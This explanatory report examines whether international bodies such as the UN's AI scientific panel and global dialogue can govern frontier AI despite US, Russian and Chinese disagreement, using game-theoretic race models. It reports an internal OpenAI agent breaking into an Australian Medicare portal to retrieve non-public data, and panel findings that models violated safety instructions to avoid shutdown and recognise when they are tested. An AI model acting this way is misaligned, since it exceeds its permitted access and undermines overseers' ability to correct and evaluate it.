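# Can international bodies govern frontier AI when the United States, Russia and other powers disagree?

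## What would it mean for an international body to govern frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Only a few companies build them. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Governments have recently begun to set up international institutions for this technology. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and held its first global dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, and in September the United States and China agreed to hold their own talks. But the powers whose consent matters most disagree about what such institutions are for. The United States, which leads in the technology, rejects UN governance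 of it. Russia trails in the technology but can still vote, propose its own texts and use its veto in the Security Council.

Australian government documents similarly define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Neither wording contains a fixed threshold, which makes rules harder to draft. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A body with "frontier AI" in its mandate would need a way to revise fairly often which models it covers.

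China is close behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days, based on China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This compares the two countries only indirectly. Epoch AI, a research group, compared them directly and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Because the methods differ, the two figures alone do not show that the gap has closed. On either figure, though, a rule that covered only American companies would probably leave equally strong models outside it within a year. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) also reports that both countries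 have several organisations near the edge of AI capability, so China does not depend on a single laboratory.

### Why national rules may not suffice

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It was an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company's security staff had a record of the incident by 12 August. They emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff noticed the email about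 a day and a half later, but the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

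Australia now plans a regulator of its own. Any frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country would have to meet mandatory standards, notify the government rapidly of incidents and pay penalties if it failed to. This gives Australia leverage over OpenAI, which wants to operate there, but much less over a developer with no Australian business. Fines also don't give Australian inspectors access to a foreign company's test environment before an incident. The underlying difficulty, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, is that developers see more of their models' behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else does. The department called for international cooperation on standards and oversight alongside domestic law. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s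 AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese also stressed the need for global safeguards. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes this kind of incident as an "emerging global challenge".

Nearly twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, all of them on OpenAI's side. An American law requiring prompt notice to foreign governments could have removed most of that delay without an international body, so the case alone doesn't show that one is needed. But the American government might not want such a law. Ho and colleagues note that a state that expects large geopolitical benefits from AI may regulate it too little, and that people already cite national competitiveness as an argument against regulation. Some of the harm from an accident also falls on other countries. Economists call this an externality, and it is the standard argument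 for international rules on pollution and many other problems.

### Five things that "govern" can mean

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recounts this, predicts that several institutions will instead each cover some of the functions. The nuclear comparison has persisted, but it is slightly misleading because the IAEA does several jobs, and a state may accept one while refusing another.

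In 2023, Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight functions that international AI bodies could perform and grouped them into four possible institutions. *International AI Institutions*, published the same year by Maas and Villalobos at the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Both lists include ways of supplying the technology, such as joint research or shared access for countries that cannot build it. They matter here mainly as inducements, because a state might accept rules in return for access. The remaining functions mostly concern evidence and rules, and can be reduced to five: assessing evidence, convening states, setting standards, checking compliance and enforcing rules.

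The best-known body for assessing evidence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review published research and report what it supports, without prescribing policy. The panel needs states to nominate experts and approve its key documents. Government representatives and scientists go through these documents line by line, and any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Ho and colleagues were unsure that this would work for AI. One IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, and nothing comparable existed on the risks of advanced AI. Maas and Villalobos cite other scholars' point that climate researchers have rich data, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Part of the job is still feasible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesised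 the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. The UN, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and 29 nations each nominated an adviser. The experts made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Convening requires less of states. The G20, a forum of large economies, needs governments to attend and to negotiate in reasonably good faith. The usual worry is about which states to include. A very broad forum tends to be slow and may agree only on the little that every member can accept. A small club of like-minded states moves faster, but its rules may have no influence on states outside it. Maas and Villalobos note that for AI, this dispute is mostly about whether to include China.

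Standards are written statements of good practice. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, for example, produces food standards that are internationally recognized, although no one can enforce them. A standard-setting body needs technical experts from its members to write the standards, and then national regulators or companies willing to adopt them. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) still follow its standards against money laundering because they see doing so as in their own interest. States can also put pressure on one another, as when they close their airspace to flights from countries without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The obvious weakness for AI is that international standard-setting is slow, and a standard written for last year's models may be of little use for newer ones.

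Checking compliance demands much more of states. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, so it needs access to territory, facilities and records. Less intrusive checks include states' reports on themselves under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and FATF's reviews of whether a country has adopted the right laws and sometimes whether it applies them. For AI, the intrusive version might mean finding and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, because a state fears both that its rivals will cheat in secret, which is a reason for close inspection, and that inspectors will pass its own secrets to those rivals, which is a reason against it.

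Enforcement means penalizing a breach. Maas and Villalobos treat enforcement and monitoring as one model, but the nuclear case shows why it helps to separate them. IAEA inspectors can report that a state has broken its commitments, but they cannot punish it. In 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed the sanctions. An enforcing body needs states, including some powerful ones, that will apply the penalty and bear their share of the burden. Several proposals for AI try to bypass the Council by using trade. *International AI Institutions* describes one, by Trager and others, in which members would put up trade barriers against countries whose AI oversight was not internationally certified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar scheme, in which states without certified regulation could not import advanced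 chips. Schemes like these don't need universal consent, but they do need the few states that control the chip supply, including the United States.

### Where the authority comes from

No world legislature exists, so almost all international authority depends on the consent of the states it governs. A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, normally by signing and then ratifying it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its limits on nuclear weapons do not bind them. A state that joins a treaty can often leave after giving notice.

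Most of what governments have agreed on AI so far is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and resolutions that state expectations without creating legal duties. A government can ignore a declaration without breaking any law, so soft law is sometimes rightly dismissed. But officials can negotiate it quickly and without a ratification fight at home, and national legislators can later copy it into binding statutes. Maas and Villalobos observed in 2023 that American policy was already moving away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements, which is a difficulty for anyone who insists on a treaty.

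Voting rules determine whether a single unwilling state can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and a majority (two-thirds on important questions) can pass a resolution even if the United States, Russia and China all object. With few exceptions, chiefly the UN's own budget and internal affairs, these resolutions are only recommendations. The exceptions are important because they let a majority create a new body and fund it, and the Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI by resolution. But a majority cannot oblige a government to regulate its companies, or a company to open its laboratory to inspection.

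Many other bodies work by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no member formally objects. This ensures that every member at least tolerates the outcome, but it also lets any one member block a decision. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, appoint the judges of its appeals court by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments for several years, and in December 2019 the court no longer had enough judges to hear appeals. The United States had shut down a large part of the organisation's enforcement without leaving it or breaking a treaty.

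The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose binding duties on all members, including sanctions, and can authorise force. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. *International AI Institutions* mentions a proposal by Nindler for an AI enforcement agency that could, in extreme cases, call on the Council's power to use force. The Council could conceivably authorise force against a small state, but not against the United States or China, which build nearly all frontier AI, because either could veto the decision.

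A refusal can therefore do different kinds of damage, depending on who refuses. If the United States stays out, an international body loses access to most of the leading laboratories and much of its leverage over chips, regardless of its voting rules. Russia's refusal would not change the body's access to laboratories, but Russia can block the Security Council and any forum that runs on consensus. China can do both kinds of damage. The functions also need different things from states. A panel of scientists can publish despite a government's objection, but an inspector needs the government's consent to enter a data centre. A body meant to govern frontier AI should therefore be judged by which of the five functions it could still perform if a major power refused to cooperate.

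## Why do rival states cooperate on some risks and not on others?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both governments kept building the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and explains that both sides clearly benefited from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Theories about when rivals will make such bargains come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

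### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American institute RAND, recounts that researchers there developed it in the 1950s. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay will go for the stag, and one who doesn't will settle for a hare. Reassurance may be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, because neither hunter wants to break a promise that the other is keeping. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each prisoner gains by betraying even a partner who is sure to stay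 silent.

In a simple example, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is better against a restrained rival (5 rather than 3) and against a racing one (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

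Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster in which each side loses 10, whoever causes it. The probability of disaster is 0.3 if one state races and 0.4 if both do, so each side's expected loss is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. The table shows the payoffs after subtracting these losses, with the racer's payoff first where only one state races. The last column uses lower probabilities of 0.1 and 0.15.

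| | No disaster | Risks of 0.3 and 0.4 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races | 5, 0 | 2, −3 | 4, −1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At the higher risks, if its rival restrains itself, a state gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. If its rival races, the state gets −3 by restraining itself and −2 by racing, so mutual racing is also stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the risks were 0.4 and 0.5, a likelihood of just over one in three would be enough.

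If p is the probability of disaster when one state races, a state racing alone expects a payoff of 5 − 10p. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint only when p is above 0.2. A state that puts the risk at 0.1 if one state races and 0.15 if both do will still race, because it expects 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 0.5 rather than −1 if its rival races.

Suppose two states want the same things, but one believes the higher estimates and the other the lower. The sceptical state races regardless. The worried state knows this and races too, because −2 is better than −3. Both end up worse off than under mutual restraint, even by the sceptical state's own estimate. Disagreement about evidence can therefore block an agreement even between states whose interests overlap completely. Even a body that only assesses evidence could help, if the sceptical government believed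 it. Raising that government's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would make mutual restraint possible, though the two states would still have to trust each other.

More elaborate models give a similar pattern. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the main variable is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to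 pause only if the other does. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the thresholds are only illustrative. In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" is more like very careful development than a ban. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

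Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable result. If it is moderate, the companies may either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research favours pacing, but the companies may still race even when it advances almost as fast as AI development. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Using a separate model, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that shared risks such as misuse or misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

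### Relative gains

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who think that states without a world government must always look to their own security, consider this a mistake. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) answered theorists such as Robert Keohane, who hoped that institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. He objected that a state may reject an agreement that benefits it because its rival would gain more. He quotes Kenneth Waltz, another realist, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", since a rival could use the larger share to harm them. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, though he didn't think they all want to come out ahead.

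In the example, it matters whether a state wants to be ahead or only fears being behind. A disaster that hits both sides equally leaves the 5-point gap between a lone racer and its rival unchanged. If a state wants to be ahead, and values each point of that gap at more than 0.2 of a point of its own payoff, it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint even at the higher risks. This turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A state that only fears being behind still prefers mutual restraint, but at the same weight of 0.2 it must be about 67% confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 50%. Inspections could reassure the fearful state but would do little to persuade the ambitious one.

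Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states. He argued that they matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. Intuitively, a state that refuses a good bargain to hold back one rival falls behind everyone who accepts it. This gives limited grounds for optimism about cooperation on frontier AI, where two states are well ahead of the rest and each compares itself mainly with the other.

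### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

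A team that slightly reduces its safety level is a little more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With two teams, halving enmity reduces the chance to zero.

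In the same two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the model more realistic by letting the weaker side sometimes win through luck. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when a race is highly decisive. Otherwise it reduces risk on balance, because states that discover a large gap in their capabilities compete less.

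The missile race of the 1950s shows the harm secrecy can do. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

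All this concerns information about how strong a rival is. Delay in learning whether the rival is still racing, by contrast, is usually harmful. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company learns only after a delay that its competitor has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, stopping first is a bad idea and both may race until disaster strikes. Very low trust has the same effect even with faster news. Better monitoring does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models for a while before deploying them.

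A monitoring body for frontier AI would ideally confirm that a state is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models are. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory but similarly limited what they could reveal. Bucknall and colleagues note that it permitted only certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

### What two-state models leave out

If the United States and China both hold back, a third state that trails them can continue at full speed and benefit from their restraint without giving anything up. Since its models are weaker, it may add little to the danger until it nears the frontier. Roussel and colleagues' model has only two states, but the trailing state in it behaves in much the same way. Under the same assumptions as before, except that the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once a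 catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The trailing state keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, so between the two figures the leader pauses alone.

Not every trailing state would exploit a pause by the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a trailing state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Russia is the obvious great power in this position, and it would probably need a pause lasting years to catch up.

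*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the more general worry that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most tasks. Hardly any of those projects could afford to build a frontier model today, so for now an agreement would have to cover far fewer developers.

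Leaving out private companies is a more immediate problem. A disaster costs a company its profits, but other people bear most of the harm, so companies will accept more risk than a government that counts the harm to its citizens. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Both answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. But a government that promised restraint on their behalf would still need the legal power to hold the companies to it. The promise might also not last. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a four-year presidential cycle can reward short-term decisions that are irrational for the country as a whole.

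Real people don't calculate as these models assume, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but also a risk that built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and the momentum of early choices all contributed to unsafe choices, along with appetite for risk. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment has little bearing on shared disasters, but it suggests that a race is easier to prevent than to stop.

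### Which AI risks do rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technologies. Some dangers cross borders. For example, the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies. Rivals may also want to avoid an unintended war, or to share the cost of an expensive project like the International Space Station. Bucknall and colleagues also identify four dangers of working together on AI safety. The research might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than one's own country, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

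On these grounds they judged that rivals could more easily work together on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations of models. They ranked areas of research rather than risks, and left the benefits of cooperation for others to study, but much the same reasoning can apply to risks. Cooperation on a risk depends partly on whether both sides would lose if the harm occurred, and whether preventing it would require either side to give up an advantage.

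Rival states' interests probably overlap most on preventing terrorist misuse of AI. An engineered pathogen could kill Americans and Chinese alike, and neither government gains if a private group becomes able to make one. The obstacles are mostly practical. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks draws on knowledge that states keep secret. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models they have downloaded, but the best of these models are Chinese, so a ban on releasing them would hurt China more than the United States.

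Rival states are almost as willing to cooperate on **accidents**, at least those that could cross borders or start a war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. If neither side wanted a machine to make that decision, they gave up little by promising this, which may be why they could agree on it. Governments have less reason to tell each other about accidents that embarrass them or expose a weakness. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident, which would at least let countries compare their records.

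**Loss of control**, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, would harm every state. But opinions differ widely about how likely it is. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The most direct remedy is to slow development, but that affects economic and military competition, so a government that thinks the risk is low has strong reason to refuse. Remedies that require less sacrifice are more promising. A state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI from copying or improving itself without approval, as long as sharing it revealed no secrets. That would closely resemble the case of nuclear locks in the 1960s.

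Competition for an **economic lead** only partly divides rivals. They can all grow richer from AI, and companies want products that work in each other's markets. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that matches AI situations to classic games from game theory, treats standard-setting as a coordination problem because everyone gains from a common standard, though each side may prefer its own. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. States do use standards for commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have pushed through telecommunications standards that favour Chinese interests, but the researchers regard such misuse as the exception.

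**Military advantage** leaves much less room for cooperation, since a gain in fighting power for one side is a loss for the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote President Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, two rivals are developing autonomous weapons. Both do fairly well under a strict limit that each can check, but a state that keeps developing them while the other complies gains a decisive edge. An agreement is possible, but neither side can rely on self-interest to make the other comply.

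On **control of information**, governments disagree about what the harm is. A government that censors political speech may see a foreign chatbot's frank answers as a threat, while another sees the censorship as the threat. They face no shared disaster that would give them more reason to cooperate. They could still work together on narrow technical projects, such as machine-readable marks that identify AI-generated images, because each could use the marks for its own purposes.

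A single model can pose all of these risks. A cap on training compute meant to prevent a loss of control would also restrict military and commercial uses, so a state that wants to keep its lead may reject the cap even if it also fears losing control. Measures aimed at one danger, such as a rule on nuclear command or a shared safety technique, avoid most of this problem, but they don't limit the race between states to build more capable AI.

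### Is restraint naive?

Some people who take the dangers seriously still reject any pause. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, quotes one of them as saying "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." On this view, a state that loses the race cannot retaliate by building its own system afterwards, and a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. The essay disputes this argument. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a related case in October 2025 after prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, it noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. It warned that a pause by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

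The worked example partly supports them. If the lone racer's prize is 10 rather than 5, the risk of disaster must be above 0.7, instead of 0.2, for mutual restraint to be stable. States keep agreements partly because they expect to need each other again, but a state that expects a race to bring permanent victory has less reason to care about that. In every column of the table, a state that holds back while its rival races does worse than if it had raced too.

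*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that the assumptions driving the race also make it so dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a state that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack first. The winner might lose control of its own system, and even if it didn't, the race could undermine liberal democracy. The paper argues that once states count these dangers, they face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racers may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

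This reply is strong against the claim that racing is always the better choice. It is weaker against someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, and Beijing would presumably not count damage to liberal democracy as a loss. It may be more persuasive to argue that if Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, neither government can be sure of a lead long enough to be decisive. The sceptics have a good case against restraint by one state, but their case against mutual restraint rests mainly on the claim that nobody could enforce it. Whether that is true depends on how well each side could verify what the other was doing.

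## What can the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue do without American support?

The UN has so far set up two bodies on AI, and the United States objects to both. They assess evidence and convene states, the functions that need least from governments. The UN has not tried to inspect frontier AI developers or penalise anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published its first report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, first took place in Geneva the same month.

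The panel and the dialogue grew out of the work of an advisory body of 39 experts, which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed seven measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a global fund for AI and an AI office within the UN. The body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. A few days after the report came out, in September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and committed to creating the panel and the dialogue. After almost another year of negotiating the details, the General Assembly passed the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 26 August 2025. It provides for one dialogue meeting a year, lasting at most two days, instead of the two meetings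 a year first proposed.

The AI resolution passed without a vote, and the United States did not demand one. It was willing to stand alone that morning. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a recorded vote on another text, about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

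### How the panel works

The panel must publish one report a year synthesising existing research, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The Assembly wanted the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel's members can write that current safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, but they can't tell governments to license developers. They also have no right to enter a laboratory or demand data from a company.

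The Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military domain. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that concern the military. This boundary is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The report describes recent models finding flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Armed forces presumably want that ability as much as criminals do.

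The panel's members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates from an open call. Guterres then proposed a list of 40, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality.

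The United States has two members on the panel, the most the rules allow, despite its objections. Newsday identifies them as Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. China also has two: Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Russia has one, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

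The Assembly provided no new money for the panel. It told the Secretary-General to use existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The panel's secretariat credits Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and says the panel could not have done its work without its donors. Washington therefore can't close the panel just by withholding a grant, but the panel relies on a few donors and on UN staff whose budget depends more on the United States than on any other country.

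### The vote of 12 February 2026

When Guterres's list came before the Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday reports that the representative, Lauren Lovelace, also said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international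 bodies and criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the panel.

The complaint about dictating is wrong as a description of the panel, which can't make or even recommend rules. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because the August 2025 resolution requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, so the Assembly did intend the process to work towards agreement. The reasons for American policy go well beyond this panel.

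Ukraine's objection was much narrower. It joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel, but abstained because of Neznamov. Its representative said that he had close links with Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns" about a conflict of interest. The bank is presumably Sberbank, which the Russian state controls. Neznamov does not run Sberbank, but he has held a senior post there as a managing director working on AI policy. Sberbank also builds its own AI models, so the possible conflict is commercial as well as political.

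There are similar questions about other members. Four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He doubts that the panel can be fully independent of companies. Critics have accused some of them of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Any one member can probably do little damage, because the panel publishes by "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The first report cites a post about Sberbank's GigaChat model, but it also cites sources on models from China, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

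Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left all this open. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The first report includes a disclaimer about broad consensus but doesn't identify who disagreed or about what. This is a weakness because a government that dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it if outsiders can't see how the panel reached it.

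### What the panel has found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work, with more than 60 online meetings and one in person in Madrid. The report covers many topics besides frontier AI, from crop forecasts to children's toys. Its main finding on frontier risk is that capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. In one study it cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

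The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how a model will behave in use. The panel said the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", through loss of control or misuse. For example, AI could help inexperienced people commit fraud, launch cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology.

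The panel's most important finding for governments is probably that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel wrote that without independent testing of the kind common in medicine and aviation, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also relies on others for evidence, since it can only review what they have published.

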